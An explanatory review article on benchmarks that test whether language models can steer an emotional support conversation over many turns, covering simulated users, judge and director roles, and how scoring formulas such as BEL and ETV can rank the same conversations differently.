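# Measuring whether language models can steer an emotional conversation, not only sound empathetic

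## Sounding empathetic and steering a conversation

People bring grief, loneliness and worry, as well as practical questions, to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For most of the past decade, researchers tested how models handle such conversations by checking whether individual replies showed understanding. Since about 2025, several groups have tried the harder task of measuring whether the person ends the conversation better off than they began it, and whether the model helped bring that about.

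A short invented exchange shows the difference. Its main character, Lin Xiaoyue, comes from *EMPA* (2026), by Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) built around simulated people in distress. She is 23 and quit her job to prepare for a graduate entrance exam in journalism. She studies from six in the morning until eleven at night, but her mock scores have stopped rising. Motivational slogans irritate her, and she doesn't want study tips because she already has a plan. At the start, a model talking to her has none of this information, only what she types.

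Suppose she writes that she gave up her job for this exam, that her scores have been flat for a month, and that quitting may have been stupid. One model answers, "That sounds exhausting, and it makes complete sense that you feel this way. You're being so brave. Keep going and it will be worth it." She writes back, "I guess. I'm just tired." The model tells her that being tired is completely understandable, she agrees that she is tired, and the conversation could continue this way for another ten turns without making progress.

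Another model answers the same first message with, "A month of flat scores would make most people doubt the plan. What did you want badly enough to quit for?" This time she writes, "Investigative reporting. Nobody has asked me that in months. They ask about the scores." She is now talking about why she chose this, which is what she most needs someone to understand. The second reply is, if anything, less warm than the first, and a rater who saw only the models' replies might well prefer the first.

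The first model is good at empathetic language, which is text that expresses understanding or warmth and can be judged one reply at a time. The second shows some empathetic control, which means moving a user's emotional state in a helpful direction over a whole conversation by tracking that state and adapting to it. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their own tests that there is "a persistent gap between empathetic language and empathetic control". They report that the models write fluent, emotionally expressive replies but are less reliable at managing how the conversation develops, especially when the user resists.

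### Steering as a loop

"Control" here has its engineering sense, as when a thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again. In a conversation, the model infers from the text what the user feels and needs, which researchers call the latent state because the model cannot observe it. The model then chooses a reply, which shifts that state a little. The user's next message gives a noisy sign of the direction of the shift, and the model uses it to revise its guess and choose the next reply. An evaluator can judge the model's language from any single reply, but judging its control requires the trajectory, the sequence of the user's states from the first turn to the last.

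A model has to infer a user's feelings from her words, which are a less accurate signal than a thermostat's temperature reading. If Xiaoyue writes "I guess. I'm just tired", the model's last reply may have soothed her, she may have given up on the conversation, or she may just be tired because it is eleven at night. A model that assumes it soothed her will keep responding in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the tasks on which developers usually test AI agents, such as repairing software. In software repair, the tester can inspect the state of the program, the goal stays the same, and the repair either works or does not. In a supportive conversation, the goal changes, perhaps from being heard to deciding what to do next, and an apparent improvement may hide an unaddressed problem.

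Resistance, which includes a user's denial, deflection, distrust or rejection of the support on offer, makes each step of the loop harder. A guarded user reveals less, so the model guesses the latent state less accurately. Sympathy that comforts a trusting user can also make a suspicious one withdraw further. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) builds both effects into its simulated users. One setting controls how early the user reveals details and deeper needs, and another controls whether the user accepts questions and support at all. With a resistant user, a model may need several turns to earn trust before it can find out what it should be helping with.

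Feedback is also delayed, with the effect of a reply becoming visible only some turns later, or after the conversation. If Xiaoyue brightens at turn nine, the cause may be a question at turn two. Immediate reactions can also mislead, because people thank the model for a pleasant reply whether or not it changes anything. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why common training methods, which reward the replies people prefer, push models towards immediate comfort. They suggest this to explain their results, but did not test it by training models differently.

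### The psychology behind the tests

Psychologists divide empathy into parts that can occur separately. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks and feels. Affective (or emotional) empathy is sharing the feeling. A third, motivational part is the wish to relieve the other person's distress, which connects the first two to action.

All of these describe something inside the person who empathises, and it is unclear whether a language model has anything comparable. Zhang and colleagues keep the division but redefine each part by what happens to the user. Cognitive empathy means that the model understands the user's concern accurately and, where useful, changes how the user sees the problem. Affective empathy means that the user feels seen and accepted. Motivational empathy, which they also call proactive, means that the user becomes more able to act, and advice alone does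 not count. Each simulated user has priorities among the three. Xiaoyue's are high for motivational empathy, medium for affective and low for cognitive, so even an excellent analysis of her revision timetable would not meet her main need.

A second borrowed idea is emotional intelligence, which the psychologists John Mayer and Peter Salovey divided into four abilities. Xiao, Double and colleagues (2022), in *Emotionally Intelligent People Use More High-Engagement and Less Low-Engagement Processes*, list them in order of complexity: perceiving emotions, using them to help with a task, understanding their causes and likely course, and managing them in oneself or others. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, a benchmark for the fourth ability, argue that a tester can often assess the first three from a fixed piece of text. They call managing emotion a "state-changing problem" because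 the evidence is what happens to the other person afterwards.

Psychologists' own tests rarely measure whether someone can steer an emotional conversation. In the most widely used one, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, people read written scenes and rate how well various responses would work. *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement* (Mortillaro and Schlegel, 2023) describes another well-known test, of emotion management, in which people pick an effective action for a short written situation. Someone could score well on either test and still be bad at comforting a crying friend.

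Xiao and colleagues linked scores on the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test to how people say they support others. Among 178 students, those with higher scores reported listening more (a correlation of 0.40) and less often telling people to hide their feelings (−0.38) or that things could be worse (−0.30). The managing branch of the test accounted for most of this. But the researchers relied on the students' own reports and didn't ask their friends whether the listening had helped.

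The third idea comes from James Gross, whose 1998 process model identifies the points at which a person can influence an emotion. *Controlling unwanted memories* lists five: choosing the situation, changing it, directing attention within it, changing how one thinks about it, and altering the response once the emotion has begun. Xiao and colleagues apply the same sequence to regulating other people's emotions, and report the theory's claim that acting at the earlier points takes less effort and works better than acting at the last one. A chatbot cannot take Xiaoyue's exam for her or cancel it, so it has to work mostly through her attention and her thinking. "Keep going" is aimed at her response, while the question about why she quit is aimed at her interpretation of a flat mock score, which she had taken as a judgment on her whole decision.

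*Flourishing and integrative emotion regulation* explains that Gross's later work draws on control theory and treats an emotion as a repeating cycle of situation, attention, evaluation against one's goals, and response. According to *Interpersonal Emotion Regulation in Middle Childhood*, a kind act counts as regulating another person's emotion only when the helper intends it to change that person's state. The same comforting sentence can therefore be regulation or just good manners, depending on the helper's intention.

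The closest concept in psychology to empathetic control is adaptive empathy, the ability to adjust one's empathic responses based on how the other person reacts. Kozakevich Arbel, Shamay-Tsoory and Hertz (2021) studied it as a learning problem in *Adaptive Empathy*. In each of 20 rounds, participants saw a sad face and a line about the cause, such as a break-up. They chose between a reply that suggested another way of looking at the situation (reappraisal) and one that offered a distraction, such as a camping trip. The face then turned happy or stayed sad. Participants did not know that one kind of reply worked 80% of the time for the person shown and the other kind 20%.

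The 163 participants in the final analysis chose the better kind 74% of the time on average. The figure was 70% in a comparison task where they learned which of two closets usually held money, and 77% when they learned someone's taste in food. They also learned a preference for reappraisal more readily than one for distraction (78% against 70%), perhaps because they already believed that reappraisal helps, which suggests that a helper's assumptions can slow down learning about the person they are helping.

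People in the experiment who said they tend to imagine how others feel did somewhat better at adaptive empathy, but people who said they catch others' feelings easily did not. In this task, then, feeling with someone was not linked to learning what helps them, though Kozakevich Arbel and colleagues caution that emotional empathy might matter more face to face. Learning was also easier in their task than it is with Xiaoyue, because feedback was immediate, came as a plain smile or its absence, and reflected a preference that never changed.

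In *Inter-brain plasticity underlies empathic learning in social interactions*, Shamay-Tsoory (2022) observed that few studies of human empathy had examined whether an empathic response changes the recipient's state.

### Early datasets and single-reply tests

The best-known early resource for language models is EmpatheticDialogues. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, paid 810 US crowdworkers to hold 24,850 conversations, averaging 4.3 utterances, about situations in which one speaker had felt one of 32 emotions. They trained models to produce the listener's next line, and human raters judged these models more empathetic than models trained only on internet conversations. This was a sensible target in 2018, when it was still hard to get a model to write a decent sympathetic sentence. But the test could not measure whether a model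 can steer a conversation, because each scored reply answered a conversation that two people had already finished.

ESConv, a dataset of emotional support conversations, started from a definition much closer to the current one. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call a conversation effective if the person's negative emotion is less intense at the end. They warned that a supporter who only comforts, and never helps the person towards some change, may not improve matters. Help-seekers rated the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation, and rated the supporter's helpfulness after every two messages. In the paper's example conversation, the intensity fell from 5 to 2. Of the 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, only 425 passed the training.

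The before-and-after rating was used to select good human conversations. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of the field, lists other measures for the models trained on those conversations. Three were automatic scores of how closely a reply resembles a reference reply written by a person. The rest were human ratings of fluency, comforting, suggestions, and how well the model identified the problem. None of them measures the drop in distress that Liu and colleagues had used to define success.

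As models improved, testers began to measure emotional understanding with harder tests such as EQ-Bench (2023) and EmoBench (2024). Zhu and colleagues describe the EQ-Bench approach as asking a model to infer mental states and choose an appropriate response, and they place EmoBench among tests of emotional understanding. They object that in all these tests the model cannot affect what the user says next. In Mayer and Salovey's terms, the tests cover the third branch, understanding emotions, but not the fourth, managing them. *Closing the Affective Loop* (2026) describes a current move from snapshots to trajectories, and cites ETrajEval, which tests whether models improve and stabilise a user's emotions over time.

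### How good the language already is

Part of the reason for the move is that language models now show little weakness in single replies. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared AI-written and human-written replies to accounts of personal experiences. They rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when the human writers were trained crisis responders and even when the raters knew who had written each reply.

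Those raters were bystanders, but in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants received the replies themselves and chose whether they came from a human or an AI. In three of the four studies, participants imagined themselves in a described situation, made their choice, and rated the reply they received. In the fourth, 148 people described events from their own lives, made the same choice, and later received replies written for them. Participants chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time, but they rated the AI replies as more empathetic and said those replies made them feel more heard.

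That advantage was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale against replies by student research assistants, but only about 0.2 points against human replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality, some of them written by crisis responders. Participants rated AI replies only when they had chosen AI, so they may have been more receptive to those replies. Still, AI replies received higher ratings in all four studies.

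It is less clear why people keep choosing humans. One theory is that empathy is valuable because it takes effort to give, but Wenger and colleagues found that participants thought the AI had put in more effort. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggested that people may accept less skilful empathy from someone who knows them. The studies could not test this because every human responder was a stranger.

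The four studies by Wenger and colleagues also could not test control of a conversation, because each participant read one reply to each situation and could not answer it. The researchers leave open what happens over repeated interactions. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the AI replies in three of the studies. It came twelfth of sixteen in EMPA's ranking, where simulated users answer back and a judge model scores the conversations.

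## Simulated users who resist and hide what they need

In benchmarks where the user replies to the tested model, researchers have a language model play the user so that every tested model meets the same person in the same mood. Real people in distress would be the most realistic choice, but they couldn't reproduce the same fresh distress in sixteen separate conversations. Much of the test's difficulty depends on how researchers write the character. Every model looks skilled if the user cheers up at the first kind word, and a user who states her needs in her opening message leaves the tested model nothing to infer.

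### Giving the user something to hide

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, an early benchmark of this kind. SAGE builds each simulated user from four parts: a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention.

A language model writes the persona from a few character traits, three sentences the person might say to friends, and an age. It invents a name, a job, habits, hobbies and a way of speaking. The traits for emotional support conversations include anger, suspicion and anxiety. The background is a story about what has gone wrong, how the person felt at each stage, and which remedies have failed. The goal is a heart-to-heart talk, and the hidden intention is what the person wants from it but must not state outright.

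SAGE's 100 scenarios cover eight hidden user intentions. In 15, the user wants advice that would solve the problem, and in 12, they want someone to listen while they express their feelings. In 13, they want sincere praise for something specific they did, and in 11, they want to hear that none of it was their fault. A user who complains about a boss could therefore want a plan or find one insulting.

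Each turn then has two steps. In the first, the simulated user works out how the last reply changed its emotion level, a number from 0 to 100 that combines mood with interest in the conversation. The prompt makes it consider what the other party was trying to express, whether that fits the hidden intention, what the character is thinking, and how the character feels about the reply. It then chooses a change between −10 and +10. In the second step, it uses this reasoning and the new emotion level to choose an attitude, an aim and a tone, and writes its message.

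Suppose the hidden intention is to receive praise for standing up to the boss, and the tested model replies with five tips for handling difficult managers. In the first step, the simulated user notes that the reply offers advice but ignores what the character did, and takes six points off. In the second, it decides to be cool but polite and writes, "Right. I've tried most of that." The tested model sees only this message. Because the simulated user decides how the character feels before choosing the wording, the character can also warm slightly to a good question and still answer it curtly.

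The user responds positively when the emotion level is above 70 and negatively when it is below 40. At 100 the user says thank you and goodbye, and below 10 the user leaves. Since one reply can add at most ten points, a user at 40 needs at least six good replies to reach 100.

The model that writes the simulated user's background also lists in advance which kinds of reply will raise that user's mood and which will lower it. This keeps the character consistent across tested models, but a reply that helps in a way not on the list may get little credit.

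*EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the simulated user's hidden intention change during the conversation, whereas SAGE keeps it fixed. It splits the user into three agents, each a language model with one job. After every reply, the Thinker updates how the user sees the situation, what the user feels, and what the user now wants from the conversation. The Talker turns that private state into a message. After the conversation, the Evaluator rates the support from the user's point of view. The program keeps one record of only the messages, which the tested model can read, and another that also includes the user's inner states.

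EmoHarbor has 100 user profiles, which cover 28 occupations and 16 kinds of problem. They are based on questionnaires that real people filled in and language models then refined and expanded. To show why the private state matters, Ye and colleagues describe two people who have each given a bad presentation and are told "Don't be too hard on yourself." The first, a perfectionist, may feel that the remark belittles her sense of responsibility, while the second, who is resilient but frustrated, may find it encouraging. A judge who read only the reply would give it the same mark in both cases.

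### Making characters from real conversations

SAGE has a model invent its characters from seed words. For EMPA, Zhang and colleagues started from real conversations collected by a professional crowd team. They removed irrelevant and sensitive material, then had a language model find the passages where someone needed empathy and record their main psychological features. In a manual check of 200 samples, this step was 91% accurate. A language model then built a new person and story around each set of features, to try to keep the emotional structure of the original conversation.

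Each scenario consists of a persona card and a crisis event that makes the person want to talk. Lin Xiaoyue's card is several pages long and includes her parents making her give up art classes as a child and the month she spent teaching in a remote mountain area as a student. Her crisis event looks minor from outside. Leaving the library one evening, she passes an elderly professor watering a gardenia that looks half dead. He reminds her of a boy at school who spent a term building a star projector from scrap, which burned out after less than a minute. She realises that she quit her job for the same kind of reason, and that nobody around her can see it.

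The card also lists what would hurt her, including "It's fine if you don't get in", which a model could easily write as reassurance.

The two entries on the card that most affect how hard she is to help are the ranking of her needs and her empathy threshold, which is how much she demands before she accepts support. Her threshold is medium, so she dislikes canned sympathy but will accept an awkward attempt if it seems sincere. Users with a high threshold reject both generic comfort and performative empathy, meaning emotional or formulaic wording that misses what they need.

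Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 scenarios and chose 30 for the published ranking. Half of the 30 users have a high threshold, and 26 of the scenarios are of medium difficulty or harder. They call this set a stress test. A low EMPA score is therefore evidence that a model struggles with guarded people, but much weaker evidence of how it would do with typical users.

### A director behind the conversation

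An EMPA conversation has four roles. The simulated user writes a message and the tested model replies. At fixed intervals, a judge model reads the latest exchanges and records, with quotations as evidence, whether the replies helped or harmed the user on each of the three needs. A formula turns those records into a new estimate of the user's state. The fourth role, the director, reads a summary of that estimate and decides whether to continue, adjust or end the conversation. It then gives guidance to the simulated user, who writes the next message.

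The director chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as releasing one of the user's memories, adjusting strategy, changing the pace or stopping. It cannot rewrite the persona card. With Xiaoyue, it might release the memory of the star projector once she begins to trust the model, to give her something more revealing to talk about. The program logs every action, so a researcher can later see what the director did and when.

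The director can make comparisons between models unfair, because it responds to how well the tested model seems to be doing. In any interactive test, two models soon have different conversations because the user reacts to what each one writes, and that is intended. The director adds to this difference. It might release a memory when a conversation has stalled, which gives a weak model a clue that a strong one never needed, or it might wait for progress, which gives the strong model the extra material. Either policy could narrow or widen the gap between them.

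The judge's mistakes can spread in the same way. If it wrongly records that a reply helped Xiaoyue make progress, the error enters her estimated state, and the director steers her as if she had opened up. Her next message may then look as if she had made that progress.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the fixed list of actions and the logs keep the test controlled and reproducible. These features make differences between runs traceable, but they don't make the runs equivalent. The researchers don't report results with the director switched off, or a ranking in which every model faced the same interventions at the same turns. The second test would be simple to design, because the logs from one model's conversations could supply a fixed schedule for the others. Until someone runs it, small gaps in EMPA's ranking are hard to interpret. Large gaps, such as 107.2 for the top model against 33.7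 for GPT-4o, seem unlikely to come from the director alone.

### Bad news in the middle of a conversation

ETrajEval uses something close to a fixed schedule. In *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, Tan, Xiong and colleagues (2025) wrote 328 emotional contexts, from work stress and breakups to bereavement and money trouble. They added 1,152 disturbance events, pieces of bad news that fit the context and arrive partway through the conversation.

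One simulated user is an office worker who is being isolated by a new colleague who spreads rumours and takes credit. At turn 11 he learns that his superior has taken him off a core project and given his task to that colleague. At turn 21 his manager copies the whole team on an email criticising his report for a figure that the same colleague had "helpfully" supplied. At turn 31 he sees a photo of everyone on the team except him at afternoon tea.

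The program shows each event to the simulated user but not to the tested model. The model sees only the next message, which may be angrier or more hopeless than the last, and has to work out that something has happened. If it was following a plan for the conversation, it must notice that the plan no longer fits. This tests tracking of the user's state more directly than SAGE does, because the change has a cause outside the conversation and the researchers know exactly when it occurred.

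In other respects, ETrajEval gives the tested model more help than SAGE does. Tan and colleagues tell the model to act as a professional counsellor and assign it a strategy, such as helping the user reinterpret events or make small changes to their surroundings. SAGE's instructions are a single sentence about being an emotionally intelligent conversational partner. A good result in ETrajEval therefore partly reflects how well a model carries out an assigned strategy.

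Tan and colleagues used 118 of the contexts, with zero, one or three events. Each conversation ran for 40 turns after a prepared opening. Users recovered more slowly when several events occurred, and the better models coped better with these events. Such a disturbance is a setback, however, which is different from resistance. The office worker feels worse after the email, but he may still be glad to have someone to tell.

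### What counsellors mean by resistance

Counsellors have long used the word "resistance" for clients who argue, change the subject, go quiet, or agree to everything and do nothing. Motivational interviewing, which the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed at first for people with drinking problems, treats resistance as partly the counsellor's doing. Older approaches often treated it as a trait of the client that the counsellor had to confront or break through. Someone who is torn about a change tends to defend whichever side the counsellor attacks. If the counsellor argues for change, the client argues against it and becomes more convinced by hearing himself do so.

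In this method, the counsellor stops pushing, reflects the objection back without disputing it, makes clear that the decision belongs to the client, and asks questions that draw out the client's own reasons for change. If a more guarded Xiaoyue wrote, "Spare me the pep talk," a reply in this style might accept the rejection and still invite her to say more: "You've had plenty of those. What do people miss when they give you one?"

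Miller and Rollnick later divided resistance into "sustain talk" and "discord". Sustain talk is the client's own arguments against changing, which they treat as a normal part of being undecided. Discord is friction between client and counsellor, which they take as a sign that the counsellor should change approach.

The simulators reproduce discord better than sustain talk. In SAGE, a reply that misses the point lowers the user's emotion, which makes the next message colder, so a clumsy model causes some of the resistance it meets. EMPA's empathy threshold is closer to the older idea of resistance as a trait. The card sets the threshold before the first message, and the tested model can meet it but not lower it, although the user's tone still changes with the conversation.

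Neither benchmark leaves much room for real indecision. Xiaoyue wonders whether quitting her job was a huge mistake, and a counsellor using motivational interviewing would probably explore both sides with her. But her card specifies that she wants someone to affirm her decision to go all in, so a model that helped her think honestly about stopping would risk making the remarks she is sensitive to.

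### Are simulated users too easy to comfort?

Training makes language models agreeable and clear, so they are poorly suited to playing someone sullen. Zhang and colleagues built thresholds into EMPA partly because earlier research on conversational search had found that general-purpose models simulate users who are overly cooperative and idealised.

The clearest evidence about emotional conversations comes from a check that Zhang and colleagues ran on SAGE. They kept the tested models the same and changed the model that played the user. The average final emotion score was 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 as the user, 58.3 with Gemini 2.5, 63.9 with the version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons before answering, and 64.8 with GPT-4o. The researchers read some of the conversations and found that GPT-4o's characters rewarded surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3's rewarded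 generic comfort less.

The order of the tested models changed much less. The four simulated users' rankings correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. Testing with an easily comforted user may therefore still show which of two models is better, but it cannot show whether either is good enough, because the average score varied by 18 points depending on which simulated user played the person in distress.

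This matters for ETrajEval and EmoHarbor because both use GPT-4o to play the user. In ETrajEval, when no disturbance event occurred, the tested models brought the user back to a neutral mood fairly quickly. One of its characters is a project manager full of despair and convinced that he is destined to fail, so a quick recovery is a little suspicious. The measurement may also explain part of the recovery, because Tan and colleagues' method for estimating emotion assumes that negative feelings fade towards neutral during a supportive conversation.

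Other results show that simulated users can be hard to please. When DeepSeek-V3 played the users in SAGE, 70 of the 100 who talked to Qwen2.5-72B ended with an emotion score below 10, the level at which they walk out. Only four did with the most successful model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. In EmoHarbor, GPT-4o played the users, and they also often ended the conversation early, usually because the support wasn't helping. GPT-4o therefore doesn't always play users as generously as it did in SAGE. The detail of the profile and the instructions seem to matter as well.

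Ye and colleagues tested this by asking people to compare pairs of simulated conversations and choose the more human-like one, using a sample of 50. People preferred simulated users with a separate Thinker to those played by a single model without one, and they chose users with full profiles over users with only basic details in 64% of comparisons. But both results compare one simulator with another, so they don't show how close the better one comes to a real person. The judges were also looking for human-likeness in general, which a cooperative character can have too.

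EMPA's thresholds are a more direct remedy, and the tested models do score lower with high-threshold users than with receptive ones. The lower scores could come from a more guarded user, a stricter judge or both, because the judge also reads the persona card and is instructed to rate each reply by that person's threshold. Having the same judge rate both sets of conversations without being told which users had high thresholds would help separate the two explanations.

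Other researchers have tried adding controls. The dual-loop simulator from the previous section sets openness and acceptance separately, so a character can be talkative and still refuse every suggestion. Another approach makes the simulated user explicitly track its goal so that it doesn't drift during a long conversation. The SAGE paper recommends using several different models as the user and comparing the results, which at least shows how much the scores depend on the choice of model.

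None of these remedies deals fully with simulated users who understand themselves too well. SAGE tells its characters to be brief, to talk about events instead of abstract feelings, and to hint at their needs without disclosing them, but the character still knows what it is withholding. Xiaoyue's card includes a stage of self-examination in which she realizes that she has been letting exam scores crowd out her reasons for wanting the degree. A real person in her position might not have realized this, and might sincerely believe that she needs a better revision timetable. A model would have to help her discover the need, which is harder than guessing something the user already knows.

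### How late can an effect appear?

The four simulators differ in how often they update the user's state and in what ends a conversation.

| Benchmark | When the user's state changes | What ends the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | After every reply | Emotion reaches 100 or falls below 10 |
| EMPA | At fixed intervals, when the judge reads the latest turns | Success, failure, the director's decision or a turn limit |
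| ETrajEval | Every turn, with added events at set turns | 40 turns |
| EmoHarbor | After every reply | The user leaves, or 15 turns |

Zhang and colleagues do not state EMPA's turn limit or the interval between judgements, but they report the average total progress per conversation and the average progress per turn. Dividing the first by the second suggests that conversations lasted roughly 8 turns with the top model, Claude 4.6 Opus, and 15 with Seed 2.0, which ranked sixth. EmoHarbor's limit of 15 turns is slightly below the average of 17 to 18 that Ye and colleagues give for real support conversations.

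The simulated user rereads the conversation before each message, so a question from turn two can still affect it at turn nine, but only if the model playing the user makes the connection by itself. SAGE has no rule for delayed effects, and its emotion score changes in response to the latest reply. If Xiaoyue finds a question uncomfortable at first and useful later, her score drops immediately, and if it was already low, she may leave before the question helps her.

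An early ending can also mean either that the user is satisfied or that the user is fed up, and SAGE distinguishes the two. EmoHarbor's program ends the conversation at phrases such as "That's all" as well as "I don't want to continue". Ye and colleagues treat early endings as a sign that the model failed, and they found that ineffective support was the main reason for them. However, a user who left after six turns because she had what she needed would also be counted as a failure.

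ETrajEval comes closest to showing time passing, with an email arriving in one turn and a photo of the afternoon's tea break ten turns later. But its conversations, like those in the other three, have no breaks in which the user could sleep, talk to a friend or try a suggestion. So none of the four can show whether a conversation changed anything afterwards, such as leading the user to make a difficult phone call the next morning, regardless of how it felt at the time.

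A benchmark could pause Xiaoyue after the first conversation, move her story forward three days to her next mock exam, and then have her come back. This would be easy to program, but it would be hard to decide how the conversation had affected her over those three days, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Without records of real people over the same period, the simulator would only reproduce its designers' guess.

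## Scores that follow the user's emotional state

A simulated conversation produces a list of numbers, such as the user's mood after each reply. To compare models, researchers have to reduce that list to a single score, and two reasonable methods can rank the same conversations in opposite orders.

Suppose Xiaoyue talks to two models, and her mood starts each conversation at 40 out of 100. One model asks why she quit her job. She admits she is afraid she made a mistake, and her mood falls to 30, then 25, before rising to 70. The other encourages her from the start, and her mood rises to 50, then 60, then 70.

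### The end point

SAGE uses only the last number. If e₀ is the user's emotion at the start and eₙ the emotion after the final reply, the score for the conversation is eₙ, and a model's overall score is the average over 100 simulated users. Both of Xiaoyue's conversations score 70. (In SAGE itself, the rise from 25 to 70 would take at least five replies.)

Scoring only the user's final mood has some merit, because a fall in mood can be part of getting help. *PsychēChat* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling model built on emotion-focused therapy, which tries to bring people into contact with painful feelings so that those feelings can change. The paper gives the example of an unemployed person who asks "Am I a failure?", then adds "Maybe it's just for now", and finally asks "Am I even worth believing in?" A counsellor who answers only the latest message might offer encouragement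 and miss the deeper need to feel valued. In this kind of therapy, the order of someone's emotions is evidence about what they need, but a drop in mood isn't necessarily a mistake. An end-point score doesn't penalise a temporary drop caused by a painful question, but it also gives the same 70 to a model that carelessly hurts Xiaoyue and then wins her back.

The simulated user's final emotional state can distinguish models that a judge rates similarly for conversation quality. Xia and colleagues ran several models on SAGE and on ESC-Eval, which rates conversations for qualities such as fluency and empathy. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both received 10.0 for empathy on ESC-Eval, but they scored 54 and 77 on SAGE. SoulChat, a model trained for psychological support, received 8.0 for empathy but scored 5 on SAGE, where about 93% of its simulated users left the conversation.

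SAGE ends a conversation when the user's emotion score reaches 100, so a user who gets there finishes with the highest possible score, while one who hovers around 90 keeps talking and can still be disappointed. The user's mood therefore partly determines when the final score is taken.

An average score can also hide how many users end the conversation with very low scores. In Zhang and colleagues' results for SAGE, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 have almost the same average, 62.9 and 62.7, but 25 users ended below 10 with Gemini and only 14 with o3. These counts matter when choosing a model for distressed people, and SAGE reports them alongside the average.

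### The average level

ETrajEval measures the whole path of the user's emotion. SAGE's simulated user reports its own emotion, whereas ETrajEval uses a separate language model to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely each of the user's messages is to express a positive emotion rather than a negative one. A score of 0.5 means the two are equally likely. The score is closer to a measure of the model's confidence than of the emotion's intensity, so an unmistakable but mild "that's nice" could score higher than an ambiguous message from someone who feels much better.

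Tan and colleagues calculate three measures from these estimates. The simplest is the Baseline Emotional Level, or BEL. Despite the name, it is the average over the conversation, leaving out the starting mood:

BEL = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here s₁ is the user's mood after the first exchange and sₙ the mood after the last. On the 0-to-1 scale, Xiaoyue's first conversation has a BEL of (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.70) / 3, or about 0.42. The second, in which the mood climbs steadily, scores much higher, at (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.70) / 3, or 0.60.

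### Movement between moods

To measure whether a model is good at lifting people out of low moods, which an average cannot show, Tan and colleagues treat the user's mood as a first-order Markov chain, meaning that the probability of each next mood depends only on the current one. They divide moods into levels and estimate, for every pair of levels, how often a user at one moves to the other after a single exchange. If a user was at a low level four times and rose to a high level after two of those times, the estimated probability of that rise is 2/4, or 0.5.

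The assumption is strong for emotional conversations. Two users may both be at 0.5, one because she has just begun to trust the model and the other because it has just misread her. The chain assigns both the same probabilities for their future moods. In the chain, a question at turn two can also affect turn nine only through the moods in between. The estimate also assumes that the probabilities stay the same throughout the conversation, although ETrajEval deliberately delivers bad news partway through.

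The measure that uses these probabilities is Emotional Trajectory Volatility, or ETV:

ETV = Σ w(i) × (j − i) × [P(i→j) − P(j→i)]

The sum covers every pair of moods where i is lower than j. For each pair, it subtracts the probability of moving down from the probability of moving up and multiplies the difference by the distance between the moods. The weight w(i) is larger for lower moods because Tan and colleagues consider an improvement more valuable when someone feels worse.

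With only two moods, low (0) and high (1), and a weight of 1, the formula reduces to one subtraction. Suppose a user's moods run low, low, high, high, high, low, low, high, high, high. Her mood rises after two of the four exchanges that begin low and falls after one of the five that begin high, so her ETV is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

ETV measures net upward movement, and a high value is good. A user who rises once and stays high has an ETV of 1. A user who alternates between low and high at every turn has an ETV of 1 − 1 = 0, even though this is the most volatile pattern possible.

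### How the working formula brings volatility back

Tan and colleagues don't calculate ETV this way in practice. Forty turns are too few to estimate reliable probabilities between many levels of mood, so they treat every observed value as its own state, visited once. The formula then becomes a sum over the steps that the user actually took:

ETV = (1/n) × Σ (1 − sₜ₋₁) × (sₜ − sₜ₋₁)

ETV multiplies each change in mood by the distance of the earlier mood from 1, then averages the results. For Xiaoyue's steady climb, the three terms are 0.6 × 0.1, 0.5 × 0.1 and 0.4 × 0.1. They add up to 0.15, and dividing by three gives an ETV of 0.050. For the conversation with the dip, the terms are 0.6 × (−0.1), 0.7 × (−0.05) and 0.75 × 0.45, which add up to 0.2425 and give an ETV of 0.081. The conversation with the dip therefore scores higher on ETV, although it scored lower on BEL.

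This might look like a sensible reward for rescuing someone from a low point, but the model in the example was talking to her when she reached that low point. A little algebra shows how general the effect is. Before the division by n, the sum always equals

½ × [(1 − s₀)² − (1 − sₙ)²] + ½ × Σ (sₜ − sₜ₋₁)²

The first part depends only on where the user started and finished. The second adds the squared size of every step, whether up or down. If two conversations have the same length, start and finish, the one with the larger total of squared steps gets the higher ETV.

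The original definition does not have this property, because it gives a rise between two moods and the fall back the same weight. The working formula bases the weight on the mood before each step, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 gets a weight of 0.6 and the fall back gets 0.2. A user who swings from 0.4 to 0.8 and back twice ends where she began, yet gives the model an ETV of 0.08, which is higher than the ETV for the steady climb from 0.4 to 0.7.

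Tan and colleagues defend the weights by arguing that small fluctuations in a good mood are harmless, while a further drop in a bad mood is serious. That is reasonable for small fluctuations, but the squared steps can add up over 40 turns, while the first part can never exceed a half. In their results, BEL and ETV mostly follow the same trends, and Kimi K2 has the highest value of both in English, so the conflict in Xiaoyue's case may be uncommon in their data. They don't report how much of each model's ETV comes from lasting improvement and how much from swings, though this would be easy to calculate from the trajectories.

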